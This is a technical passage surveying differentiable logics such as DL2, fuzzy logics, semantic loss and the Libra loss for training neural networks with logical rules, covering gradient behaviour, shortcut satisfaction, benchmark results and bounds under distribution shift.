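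| s ≠ t | a fixed positive number if s = t, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

DL2 handles "not" without a separate function. It moves each negation inward until it reaches a comparison, then reverses the comparison, so "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s".

The loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. This is true of each comparison, and the connectives preserve it. "And" adds the losses, which are non-negative, so the sum is zero only if all of them are. "Or" multiplies them, so the product is zero if any of them is.

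The shark rule might become "the output for shark is at most 0.5, or the output for fish is at least 0.5". If the outputs are 0.9 for shark and 0.3 for fish, their distances from these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The slope of the loss for each output equals the other output's distance in magnitude, so a small gradient step raises "fish" twice as much as it lowers "shark".

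The DL2 loss also has a slope in some places where Łukasiewicz logic is flat. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two numbers that should both be 1 but start at 0.2. The Łukasiewicz "and" has the value max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and it stays at 0 if either number rises a little. The DL2 loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and falls as soon as either number rises.

DL2's rules can also cover quantities that are not probabilities. For a network that generates images of galaxies, Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring the output's total brightness to equal the input's. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they added up the probabilities of "baby", "boy", "woman" and similar classes, and required the total to be close to 0 or close to 1. The loss peaks at 0.5 and falls toward each limit, so training pushes the total toward the nearer limit. DL2 can also search for inputs that break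 a rule and train on them.

Because the distances are unlimited, their scale matters. Fischer and colleagues note that when a sum combines terms of very different sizes, gradient descent tends to reduce one and neglect the other. Using a product for "or" causes a more basic problem. If A has a loss of 2 and B has a loss of 3, then "A or B" has a loss of 6, although it is easier to satisfy than A alone. This violates monotonicity, the axiom that a stricter rule must have at least as large a loss. Semantic loss satisfies this axiom. When both distances are below 1, "or" lowers the loss as it should, so changing the units from meters to centimeters can cause the violation.

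DL2's functions also have kinks, for example where s = t. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, smoothed out such kinks in a similar loss for rules about sequences of events, such as the movements of a robot. They replaced max(a, b) with γ log(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)), which approaches the true maximum as γ shrinks to zero. They used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that in this limit the loss tends to zero exactly when the rule holds. For any positive γ, however, there is a small penalty even for outputs that satisfy the rule, such as a loss of γ log 2 for the rule s ≤ t when s = t. They also found that the code for an earlier paper on such rules did not match its text, because the code defined "not equal" differently and left out part of the loss for "until".

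### The same rule with different penalties

Equivalent formulas can have very different fuzzy truth values. For the earlier outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, two natural ways of writing the rule "exactly one of three" in Łukasiewicz logic give nearly opposite results.

| Formula | Truth value | Slopes for the three outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only the first, or only the second, or only the third | 0.1 | 1, −1, −1 |
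| at least one, and no two together | 0.9 | −1, 0, −1 |

Training raises the leading output and lowers the others if the rule is written as a list of cases, but it lowers the leading output if the rule is written as "at least one, and no two together".

Xu and colleagues tried both styles as a baseline for their MNIST experiments. The list of cases gave a constant value of 1. The formula combining "at least one" with "not both" stayed within 0.01 of 1, and no tuning produced a useful training signal. Algebra explains this second failure if the class probabilities sum to 1, as they do in most classifiers. "At least one" is then completely true, and so is every "not both", because no two probabilities can sum to more than 1. The rule's truth value is therefore 1 however unsure the network is. The constant value from the list of cases is weaker evidence against fuzzy logic, because the formula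 printed in the paper's appendix requires exactly one output to be *false*.

Differentiable logics can also penalize a model on rules that no output could break. In *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) computed the average truth values, over all possible inputs, of a set of statements that are always true in ordinary logic. Under product logic with material implication, "if P then P" has the value 1 − p + p², which averages 0.83. Łukasiewicz logic did best, with most of the statements averaging 1, while most averaged between 0.75 and 0.79 under Gödel logic with material implication. In training, a penalty on "if shark then shark" under product logic would push the output for "shark" toward 0 or 1, whichever was closer, although the rule contains no information about sharks.

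No choice of operators removes this dependence on wording entirely. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that an "and" operator cannot have all three of these properties:

- Its value rises when any one of its parts becomes truer ("shadow-lifting").
- "P and P" has the same value as P (idempotence).
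- The placement of brackets in "P and Q and R" doesn't matter (associativity).

The Gödel minimum lacks shadow-lifting, and multiplication lacks idempotence. Averaging has both properties but is not associative. For example, averaging 1, 0 and 0 in pairs gives 0.25 if we start with the first two values and 0.5 if we start with the last two. Semantic loss avoids this trade-off because it does not compute the value of "P and Q" from the values of P and Q alone.

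### When a lower loss is further from the rule

Developers use the loss to measure how close a network is to obeying a rule, but a network with a higher loss can be closer to obeying it. Suppose that under DL2 one network misses both halves of "A or B" by 0.3, for a loss of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Another misses A by 0.1 and B by 0.95, for a loss of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The second network has the higher loss, but it only needs to change by 0.1 to obey the rule, while the first needs to change by 0.3.

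A similar mismatch arises when an application assigns every tag whose output is above 0.5. Outputs of 0.51 for "shark" and 0.49 for "fish" then break the rule that sharks are fish, while 0.9 and 0.55 obey it. The Łukasiewicz penalty is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.35 for the second. Product logic and semantic loss also give the larger penalty to the pair that obeys the rule. A falling penalty therefore doesn't show that violations are falling, so they need to be counted separately.

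In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2022) instead round each output to 0 or 1 and check the rule on the rounded values. For the shark rule, the main part of the loss is shark × (1 − fish), which is 1 if the tags break the rule and 0 if they obey it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent would learn nothing from this loss. The straight-through estimator, a technique from training networks with binary weights, rounds when computing the loss but treats the slope of rounding as 1 when computing the gradient. If the outputs are 0.9 for "shark" and 0.3 for "fish", they round to 1 and 0, the loss is 1, and training lowers "shark" and raises "fish" at equal rates. Where the tags already obey the rule, another term, whose value is always zero but whose slope is not, makes the network more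 confident in them.

The method needs only matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors handle in large batches. For the task of learning digits from the sum of two images, the rules form a matrix with 19 rows, one for each possible sum, and 119 columns. Yang and colleagues found that the method scaled much better than methods that rely on circuits or symbolic solvers. However, it uses a fictitious gradient, which they show is the gradient of a sawtooth function that stays close to the rounded value, rising steadily and dropping back at the end of each tooth. A small step along this gradient may therefore leave the actual loss unchanged.

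### Which logic works best

Medina Grespan and colleagues compared four versions of fuzzy logic on MNIST. One network learned to read digits from labeled images. A second learned to give the last digit of the sum of the digits in two images, and a third learned to give the last digit of their product. The only training signal for these two was a rule, applied to 5,000 unlabeled pairs, that linked their answers to the digit reader's. With 1,000 labeled digits, the results on test images were as follows.

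| | Digits correct | Sums and products correct | Pairs that obey the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel, material | 95.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Product, material | 95.1% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| Product, residual | 96.3% | 88.0% | 89.1% |

Product logic with residual implication did best, but the comparison makes two of its rivals look better than they are. Gödel logic was unstable unless training began with product logic. The true Łukasiewicz "and" gave almost no gradient at the start, so Medina Grespan and colleagues replaced it with a simple sum. Łukasiewicz logic had preserved logical truths best, but that is evidently a poor predictor of how well a network can learn from a logic.

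A method without any rule penalty did slightly better. Medina Grespan and colleagues trained the digit reader first, used it to label the unlabeled pairs, and trained the other two networks on those labels. With 25,000 labeled digits, this method reached 93.0% accuracy on sums and products, compared with 91.8% for product logic. It works only because the two digits determine their sum and product.

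On text chunking, the task of dividing sentences into phrases, with a tenth of the training data, rules about which tags can follow one another raised F1 by only 0.3 to 0.7 points out of 100. The choice of logic mattered more, because in these experiments it also determined the loss for the labels. Even without the rules, scores ranged from 70.3 for Gödel logic to 79.5 for product logic.

Van Krieken and colleagues got a different result for implication. In their MNIST experiments, product logic with material implication raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.5%, but with residual implication accuracy was only 94.8%. The rules probably explain the difference. Most pairs of images show different digits, so the antecedent "both are zeros" is usually false, and residual implication often raised the consequent "they are the same" when it should not have. Weighted by slope size, only 4% of its increases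 to consequents were correct. In the arithmetic task, the digit reader had labels and was usually right, so raising the consequent was much safer.

The best results came from mixing operators from different logics. Van Krieken and colleagues reached 98.0% accuracy with a combination that no longer satisfies the usual logical laws. But small changes to a mixture could sharply reduce accuracy. In one set of experiments, changing only "and" and "or" from the Łukasiewicz to the product versions reduced it from 97.0% to 20.3%, although product logic had been the best of the unmixed logics. Both groups tested on images from the same collection as the training images, so their rankings might not hold on data from a different distribution.

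The penalty weight can also change how the logics rank. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) tested DL2 against fuzzy logics on image classification, trying 15 weights between 0 and 10 for each combination of dataset, rule and logic. Fuzzy logics did better on a rule with an implication, and DL2 did slightly better on a rule about groups of classes. With a poorly chosen weight, however, Gödel implication could beat logics that should outperform it in theory.

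Affeldt and colleagues argue that experiments alone can't provide a principled way to choose a logic. In 2026 they used a proof assistant to compare four fuzzy logics, DL2, and a logic originally designed for signals that change over time, and corrected several errors in earlier work. Most of the fuzzy logics lacked smoothness or shadow-lifting. DL2 and the signal logic were designed with training in mind, but logicians understand their algebra less well.

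## Obeying a rule by making its condition false

A network can bring most of these penalties to zero by predicting that a rule's condition is false. Whether training leads to this depends on the relative size of the gradients on the condition and the conclusion. For semantic loss, their ratio can be derived in a few lines.

### The gradient of P → Q

Let p and q be the network's probabilities for P and Q. A violation is P without Q, which has probability p(1 − q), so the semantic loss is −log(1 − p(1 − q)). Differentiating gives two pushes:

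push to lower p = (1 − q) / (1 − p(1 − q))

push to raise q = p / (1 − p(1 − q))

Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.1. The shared denominator is 0.73, so the push to lower p is 0.9/0.73 = 1.23 and the push to raise q is 0.3/0.73 = 0.41. Training therefore reduces the penalty mostly by making the rule's condition less probable. The push on q is larger when p + q exceeds 1, which means that the network assigns a higher probability to P being true than to Q being false. This is the case for the photograph with 0.9 for "shark" and 0.3 for "fish", where the push to lower "shark" is 1.89 and the push to raise "fish" is 2.43.

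An early imbalance grows because the push to raise q shrinks as p falls. If training could move p and q directly, in very small steps, (1 − q)² − p² would stay constant. If p starts at 0.3 and q at 0.1, this quantity is 0.72, so by the time p reaches 0, q has risen only to 1 − √0.72 ≈ 0.15. If p starts at 0.9 and q at 0.3, q reaches 1 while p is still 0.57.

Real training changes the network's parameters rather than p and q directly, which usually makes the imbalance larger. If each output comes from a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the pushes on the two sigmoids' inputs have the ratio (1 − p)/q. In the first example, that is 7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The imbalance still reverses at p + q = 1.

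### Denying P is often correct

Someone who gives P a 30% chance and Q an independent 10% chance, and then learns that P implies Q, should become more doubtful about P. The rule excludes the case where P is true and Q is false, which leaves 73% of the original probability. P is true in 3 of those 73 percentage points and Q in 10, so their new probabilities are about 4% and 14%. Gradient descent on p and q reached nearly the same values. The inference from "not Q" to "not P" is called modus tollens, and it is valid.

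Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, measured how often making a rule's condition false gives the right answer. They used the MNIST task from the previous section, with its rules about pairs of digits and 99% of the labels withheld. Under product logic with material implication, 92% of the gradient went to lowering the truth values of the rules' conditions, and 99% of this was in the right direction according to the withheld labels. Accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.9%.

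Van Krieken and colleagues also tested training that can't lower the truth value of P, the antecedent. Gödel logic's residual implication only raises the consequent, and accuracy with it fell to 90.6%. The Łukasiewicz implication has the same slope for the consequent but also lowers the antecedent, and it reached 97.0%. They concluded that researchers should embrace modus tollens, which seems right for rules like theirs, whose antecedents are false for most pairs of images.

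Making the condition false does harm when the network wrongly gives Q a low probability. For example, a network that has never seen a label for Q will give it a low probability everywhere, including on inputs where Q is true.

### The 6-and-9 experiment

This problem arises in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, where Li and colleagues replaced the labels for the 6s in MNIST with the rule that if the rotated image is a 9 (P), then the image is a 6 (Q). No image is labeled 6, so q is close to 0 on every image. Even when the network gives P a probability of 95%, the rule helps little, because with q at 0.001 the ratio (1 − p)/q is 50 to 1 in favor of lowering p.

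They tested the trained networks on MNIST and on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy | Rule obeyed | P denied | Q true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, no rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |
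| USPS, no rule | 75.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| USPS, semantic loss | 48.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| USPS, DL2 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| USPS, Li and colleagues' method | 80.2 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 75.2 |

The paper describes all of these as results for the class "6", but the accuracy figures can't be. A network that never outputs 6 would score 0% on the 6s, but about 89.4% on all ten digits, since roughly a tenth of the images are 6s. The other three columns seem to cover only the 6s. If the 97.7% for "Q true" covered every image, the network would be labeling nearly everything a 6, and its accuracy could not be 98.8%. The last column is therefore the conditional satisfaction rate with P taken from the labels, which is the only one of the earlier measures that detected the problem with a tagger that never used the tag "shark".

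Semantic loss raised the satisfaction rate on MNIST from 27.4% to 97.0% without producing a single 6. On USPS the rate was 98.8%, while accuracy was 48.7%, against 75.4% with no rule. The missing 6s can't account for this drop, because the network trained without the rule never answered 6 either. The penalty must have damaged other digits, and the 9s are the obvious candidates, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and the penalty trains the network to reject it. (Li and colleagues also ran semantic loss at half the baseline's learning rate, so the penalty may not be responsible for the whole difference.)

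The satisfaction rate doesn't distinguish the methods on USPS. Semantic loss, DL2 and the new method all have a rate of 98.8%, but their accuracies are 48.7%, 69.9% and 80.2%. The same network trained without the rule had a satisfaction rate of 27.4% on MNIST and 81.1% on USPS, because it recognized fewer upside-down 6s as 9s in the unfamiliar handwriting. A satisfaction rate can therefore rise on shifted data because the network is worse at recognizing P there.

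Li and colleagues call this problem shortcut satisfaction. It differs from the reasoning shortcuts in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, where a network obeys the rules but gives its concepts the wrong meanings.

### Dual variables and a game between two losses

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose has two parts. The first changes how the penalty combines the two ways of obeying the rule:

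1. Rewrite the rule as "not P, or Q", and give each half a cost equal to its distance from being satisfied, as DL2 does.
2. Average the two costs instead of multiplying them: rule cost = τ × (cost of "not P") + (1 − τ) × (cost of Q). The weight τ is called a dual variable, and it starts at 0.5.
3. Adjust τ by gradient descent along with the network, which moves weight toward whichever half has the lower cost. By the end, τ records how the network satisfies the rule on a given input.

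(For a rule with "and", the weights move toward the part with the higher cost, so that training attends to the worst violation.)

With DL2's multiplication, the push on Q is proportional to the loss for "not P", so it fades as the network learns to deny P. With the average, the push on Q is 1 − τ, however low p has fallen, so the network has a chance to learn the answer 6 before it has learned to deny P. The labels for 9s probably determine what happens next. They counteract any lowering of P on images that look like 9s, but no label counteracts the answer 6 on a 6, so the loss for Q can fall first, and τ then shifts toward it.

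Nothing guarantees this outcome, because the dual variables change how training proceeds but don't remove the shortcut of denying P. Li and colleagues prove that once the dual variables have converged, the penalty for an "or" is the smaller of the penalties for its two parts, which is zero whenever P is false. A network that denies P everywhere therefore still incurs no penalty.

The second part replaces the fixed penalty weight. Li and colleagues treat the rule cost as a random quantity whose target is exactly 0, and let the network's version of it have a spread δ. Apart from a correction term, the rule then adds

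log δ + (rule cost)² / 2δ²

to the label loss, so 1/(2δ²) acts as a penalty weight on the squared cost. The first term stops δ from growing until the rule costs nothing. After each step the algorithm resets δ² to the average rule cost, with a floor of 0.01. As that average falls from 1 to 0.01, the effective weight climbs from 0.5 to 50.

Li and colleagues describe this as a two-player game, in which the network's parameters lower the sum of the label loss and the rule loss while δ lowers the rule loss alone. They prove that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. Every local equilibrium of the game, where neither player can lower its own loss by a small move, is a stationary point, but some stationary points are not local equilibria.

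In the experiment, the network labeled 97.7% of the MNIST 6s correctly, though it was trained without any labels for 6s. On USPS it recognized 75.2% of the 6s, and its overall accuracy of 80.2% was close to the 82.1% of a network trained with all the labels. This is decent evidence that a rule learned through a penalty can carry over to shifted data. But the network missed about a quarter of the USPS 6s, and on nearly all of those it satisfied the rule by making P false.

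The new method also did well at predicting shortest distances in a graph, with the rules that distances are symmetric and that a detour is never shorter. DL2 raised the satisfaction rate from 43.9% to 65.3% but also raised the mean squared error from 8.90 to 14.21. The new method reached 69.0% with an error of 7.09. In a second test on shifted data, Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a rule about animals and machines and tested on STL-10, another set of photographs. The rule added 2.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on STL-10, but accuracy was still about 33 points lower on STL-10 with or without the rule.

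Li and colleagues note that the target of exactly zero penalty may not suit every rule, and that the method depends on the quality of hand-written formulas. They tested the dual variables and the adjustable weight together, so the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

### Implication bias and irrelevant inputs

In *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He, Dai and Li (2022) traced the problem to inputs unrelated to the rule. If a model gives a photograph of a bicycle probabilities of 0.05 each for "shark" and "fish", the semantic loss is only 0.05, but the push to lower "shark" is 1.0, about 19 times the push to raise "fish". The sigmoid weakens that push considerably, but most photographs don't show sharks, and their small pushes add up.

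He et al. call a loss "implication-biased" if lowering the truth value of a rule's condition still makes the rule truer when that value is already close to 0. They showed that most of the common fuzzy implications have this property, including the sigmoidal implication. Van Krieken et al. had designed that implication to flatten the slopes where the network is already confident, and it had given them their best MNIST accuracy, 97.3%.

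In their demonstration, every point was a blue circle, a green square, a red triangle or a gray star. The network had labels only for shape, plus a single rule, either "if blue then circle" or "if circle then blue", enforced by a penalty from product logic. It predicted the colors correctly at first, but after training it never predicted blue. With one of the two rules it also got shapes wrong despite having labels for them, so labeling a rule's condition doesn't always keep the network from wrongly making it false.

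The remedy is to give less weight to inputs with a low loss. He and colleagues tried three versions: dropping every input whose loss is below a threshold, squaring every loss, and squaring only the losses below the threshold. Squaring multiplies an input's gradient by twice its loss. That factor is about 0.1 for the bicycle and about 2 for the photograph with 0.9 and 0.3.

The gains depended heavily on the rules. In one task, each unlabeled example was a set of four images that formed an equation such as 1 + 5 = 06, with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 standing in for digits. With one labeled image per class, accuracy was 19.0% with the ordinary fuzzy penalty, 67.9% with semantic loss and 85.8% with the best reduced-bias loss. The semantic loss was an approximation that compiled each rule separately. The other task used CIFAR-100 and rules such as "if shark then fish", the example used here.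 With ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 43.1% with semantic loss, 44.5% with the fuzzy penalty and 45.6% with the best reduced-bias loss, so the usual penalties slightly lowered accuracy and the reduced-bias loss barely raised it. He and colleagues point out that such rules are weak, because knowing that an image shows a fish isn't enough to identify which fish it is.

Reweighting the inputs also doesn't change the balance within each input, because it multiplies the push on P and the push on Q by the same factor. For an upside-down 6 with p at 0.95 and q at 0.001, the push toward denying P would still be 50 times the push toward affirming Q. The method should help most when irrelevant inputs are the main problem and the network already has some idea of when Q is true. The version with a threshold also needs some tuning. With 40 of the 100 addition rules missing, accuracy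 fell when the threshold dropped to about 0.001.

Another idea is to strengthen each rule to "if and only if". He and colleagues tried this on the addition task, but it did not help when some of the rules were missing, because the stronger versions were then false.

### The Libra loss

The independence assumption explains only part of this. Suppose a network uses a softmax to assign probabilities to the four combinations of P and Q, so that they add up to 1. Semantic loss is then −log S, where S is the total probability of the three combinations that the rule allows. In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) proved that for a single input and a one-layer classifier, gradient descent on this loss gives all the probability to whichever allowed output started highest. This happens because gradient descent raises each allowed output's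 score in proportion to the probability that output already has.

They proposed the Libra loss instead:

Libra loss = log(1 − S) − (average of log pᵢ over the allowed outputs)

where pᵢ is the probability of output i. If k outputs are allowed, the gradient pushes each of them up by the same amount, 1/k, before the softmax, so the ratios between them stay fixed. Zombori and colleagues also proved that any other loss with this property that depends only on the allowed probabilities, and treats them alike, is a function of the Libra loss. The table applies both losses to the earlier example, with p at 0.3 and q at 0.1.

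| | At the start | After −log S | After the Libra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Q without P | 0.07 | 0 | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.63 | 1 | 0.86 |
| P without Q (forbidden) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what a person should believe after learning the rule. There, "P and Q" keeps a small probability that labels or other rules can later raise, whereas the ordinary loss reduces it to zero.

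This can matter a great deal when several constraints apply to the same input. Zombori and colleagues ran a simulation in which one training example allowed the answers A or B and another allowed A or C, so only A satisfied both. The network initially gave B and C higher probabilities than A. With the ordinary loss, it failed to learn A in six of 30 trials when there were ten possible outputs, and in all ten trials when there were 100. With the Libra loss, it learned A reliably. *Better Exploration for Symbolic Supervision* (Zombori, 2025) also reports a test on CIFAR-100 images with several candidate labels each, in which performance declined less with the Libra loss than with the other losses as the number of false candidates increased.

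The Libra loss would probably not fix the problem with the 6s by itself. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.001, keeping the ratios fixed would reduce the probability of P from 95% to about 2%, because "P and Q" starts with almost no probability. The theorems also cover only one-layer classifiers, though they hold approximately for the small deeper networks that Zombori and colleagues tried. Their experiments used sets of acceptable answers, not if-then rules. The loss also falls without limit as S approaches 1, so it does not disappear once the network obeys the rule.

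### Changing the penalty weight

Starting with a small penalty weight λ and raising it gradually does not directly prevent denial, because λ multiplies both pushes and so cancels out of the ratio (1 − q)/p. A schedule can help only indirectly, by letting the label loss bring p and q close to the truth before the rule has much influence. That requires labels that bear on Q. The 6-and-9 task has none, so q stays near 0 however long the developer waits. Even a good starting point may not be enough, as the colored shapes showed.

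Li and colleagues also tested two versions of a primal-dual method, which adjusts each constraint's weight during training according to how badly the network violates it. Both versions reduced accuracy less than semantic loss did, reaching 73.7% and 74.3% on USPS, but neither ever made Q true on either dataset. Their satisfaction rates on MNIST, 44.2% and 63.1%, came entirely from making P false. The δ in Li and colleagues' own method is also a kind of schedule, and the network trained with it learned the 6s, but they did not test δ without the dual variables.

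## How far the effect reaches beyond the inputs the penalty was computed on

A penalty affects a network only through the inputs on which the developer computes it. Breaking the shark rule on any other photograph adds nothing to the training loss, so the network's behavior there depends on what it learned from other inputs. The same parameters process every photograph, so a change that corrects one tends to correct similar ones. How similar they have to be must mostly be found by experiment. Theory provides a guarantee for new inputs from the training distribution, a much weaker one for mild shifts in that distribution, and none for kinds of input that training never included.

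### The guarantee for familiar inputs

In the first section, Wang and colleagues bound the trained model's average violation by u + 1/λ, where λ is the penalty weight and u is the lowest average violation of any available model. Their argument also gives a tighter bound. Let f be the trained model and g the model that violates the rule least, and let R be a model's average task loss and V its average violation. Because f minimizes the total loss, R(f) + λV(f) ≤ R(g) + λV(g), so f's violation exceeds g's by at most (R(g) − R(f))/λ. If g's task loss is 0.05 higher than f's and λ is 10, f's violation is at most half a percentage point above g's.

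The bound also implies that training in effect chooses from a smaller class of models, those with low violation. A smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training sample, so training error predicts test error better. Wang and colleagues measure the size of a class by its Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well its models can match random labels on m examples. For a linear classifier with c classes, the usual upper limit on this complexity is √(c/m). If a rule always excludes one class and violation is low enough, the limit drops to the average of √(c/m) and √((c − s)/m), where s depends on the inputs and is at most 1. With ten classes, that is an improvement of less than 3%. A rule that few models come close to satisfying would lower the limit more.

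Accuracy can suffer in return. If f₀ is the most accurate model available, Wang and colleagues' second result is

R(f) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V(g))

The last term is zero when the most accurate model is also the one that violates the rule least. Otherwise, training can select a less accurate classifier. For example, if a photograph shows a shark and a rule based on its caption allows only "shark" and "trout", a classifier that answers "trout" satisfies the rule but is wrong.

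| | Shark | Trout | Bicycle | Task loss | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Second model | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The total losses are 0.40 + 0.30λ and 0.45 + 0.05λ, so training picks the less accurate second model at any weight above 0.2. The rule is correct, but the second model satisfies it by moving probability to the wrong fish. Wang and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the loss of accuracy can be as large as the formula allows, even when the rule never excludes the right answer. More data doesn't remove this bias, but applying the rule at prediction time can offset some of it.

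### What a shift does to the guarantee

Wang and colleagues assume that the labeled, unlabeled and test inputs all come from one distribution. If the test distribution differs, but no input is more than B times as likely in testing as in training, the average violation grows at most B-fold, because each input's contribution to it does. At B = 10, an average violation of 2% in training can become as much as 20% in testing.

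This worst case can happen. Suppose 2% of the training photographs come from murky water, and the tagger breaks the shark rule on all of those and no others. Its average violation is 2% in training, but it rises to 20% on a test set where 20% of the photographs are murky, and to 100% where all of them are.

Increasing the penalty weight λ has limited benefit. To guarantee a violation of at most 2% when B is 10, λ has to be at least 500, even if some model obeys the rule perfectly. A weight that large can strongly bias training toward less accurate models. If the test set contains drawings of sharks and the training set contained none, B is infinite and no weight gives a guarantee. Most shifts that matter in practice are probably of this kind, since a new camera or a new person's handwriting produces images that the training distribution would almost never produce.

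DeepProbLog, one of the baselines in the 6-and-9 experiment of Li and colleagues, failed severely under shift. It connects a neural network to a probabilistic logic program and, like semantic loss, relies on compiled circuits. It obeyed the rule on 78.0% of the 6s in MNIST but on only 8.8% of those in USPS. Its accuracy also fell from 88.0% to 25.6%, so the shift harmed much more than its compliance with the rule.

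### Unlabeled inputs from the target domain

Since the penalty needs no labels, a developer can compute it on unlabeled inputs collected from wherever the model will be used. Wang and colleagues' bound on the gap between sample violation and true violation then applies to the new distribution. With 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, sampling error adds about 1.2 percentage points to the bound. The bound also includes a term for the complexity of the model class, which for a deep network may be so large that the bound is not useful.

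This guarantee covers only the rule. The labels still come from the old distribution, so no label loss on the new photographs directly penalizes the model for satisfying the rule by making its condition false.

Even without a shift, penalties on unlabeled data have had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with three unlabeled images for every labeled one. On the unlabeled images, they penalized violations of their rule that the total probability of a group of classes should be near 0 or near 1. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%. Li and colleagues later used the same rule, penalty and proportions of data with three network architectures. The table shows the percentage of test images on which the network's output satisfied the rule.

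| | No rule | DL2 | Li and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, tested by Fischer and colleagues | 74.8 | 90.9 | |
| VGG-16, tested by Li and colleagues | 63.0 | 31.2 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.5 | 78.4 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet-100 | 39.7 | 62.2 | 88.2 |

On VGG-16, the DL2 penalty raised the satisfaction rate in one paper and halved it in the other. The papers may differ in how close to 0 or 1 they required a probability to be, but that would not easily explain opposite effects. The effect on satisfaction also varied when Li and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten formulas, with the rule that two operators can't stand side by side. With labels for 2% of the training data and the penalty on another 80%, DL2 raised the accuracy of the calculated results from 57.4% to 62.9% but lowered the satisfaction rate from 64.0% to 57.5%. With 5% labeled and 20% unlabeled, both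 improved. So computing the penalty on many inputs does not ensure that the network satisfies the rule on similar ones.

Unlabeled data works best when the rule determines the answer. Fischer and colleagues trained a network without labels to predict the distance from one node of a graph to every other. The rules were that the starting node has distance 0, that crossing an edge adds at most 1, and that every other node is exactly 1 further away than one of its neighbors. Only the true distances satisfy all three. The mean squared error on new graphs was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained with labels and far below the 0.668 from always answering 1. The test graphs had 15 nodes, like the training graphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would work on larger ones.

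In all of these experiments, the unlabeled inputs came from the same source as the test inputs. The results therefore show how well a penalty works on a distribution it covers, which is probably the best a developer with unlabeled target data can expect.

### Searching around each training point

Another way to extend the penalty's reach is to compute it on inputs that aren't in any dataset. DL2 can do this for rules that should hold throughout a region, such as all valid images that differ from a training image by at most 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training image, it does the following:

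1. Start from a point in the region.
2. Search for a violation by gradient descent on the loss for the *negated* rule. If a step leaves the region, return to the nearest point inside it.
3. Update the network to lower the rule's own loss at the point where the search ended.

The second step is called projected gradient descent. Researchers already used it in adversarial training, which makes classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. As the network improves, the search moves to the remaining violations, so the penalty applies where the network is doing worst.

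One set of rules for CIFAR-10 concerned similar classes. For example, a picture of a car should get a higher score for "truck" than for "dog". A network trained without these rules obeyed them on 93.7% of the images themselves. Another network trained without them obeyed them on only 50.5% when Fischer and colleagues searched for violations near each image, though this test also required a larger margin between the scores. Training on the violations that the search found raised the 50.5% to 99.4% and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 89.0%.

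Another of the paper's results is probably weaker than it looks. A robustness rule for CIFAR-10 went from holding for around 0% of images to around 99.95%, with accuracy unchanged at 92.2%. According to the paper, the rule requires a high probability for the correct class throughout a region around each image. But that region includes the image itself, so a network that misclassifies 7.8% of images can't meet the requirement for 99.95% of them. Fischer and colleagues probably enforced the rule on raw scores, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, as in another version of the rule in the same paper. Adding the same amount to all ten raw scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network can lift the correct class's raw score above a fixed threshold without classifying any image better.

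Rules that cover more distant inputs were harder to teach. One such rule required the network's predictions to change evenly along the line between two nearby training images of different classes. The penalty raised the rate at which the network satisfied this rule from 17.6% to 42.2% on MNIST and from 21.2% to 53.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Fischer and colleagues also estimate that training with the search typically takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and for robustness on MNIST it took about 60 times as much.

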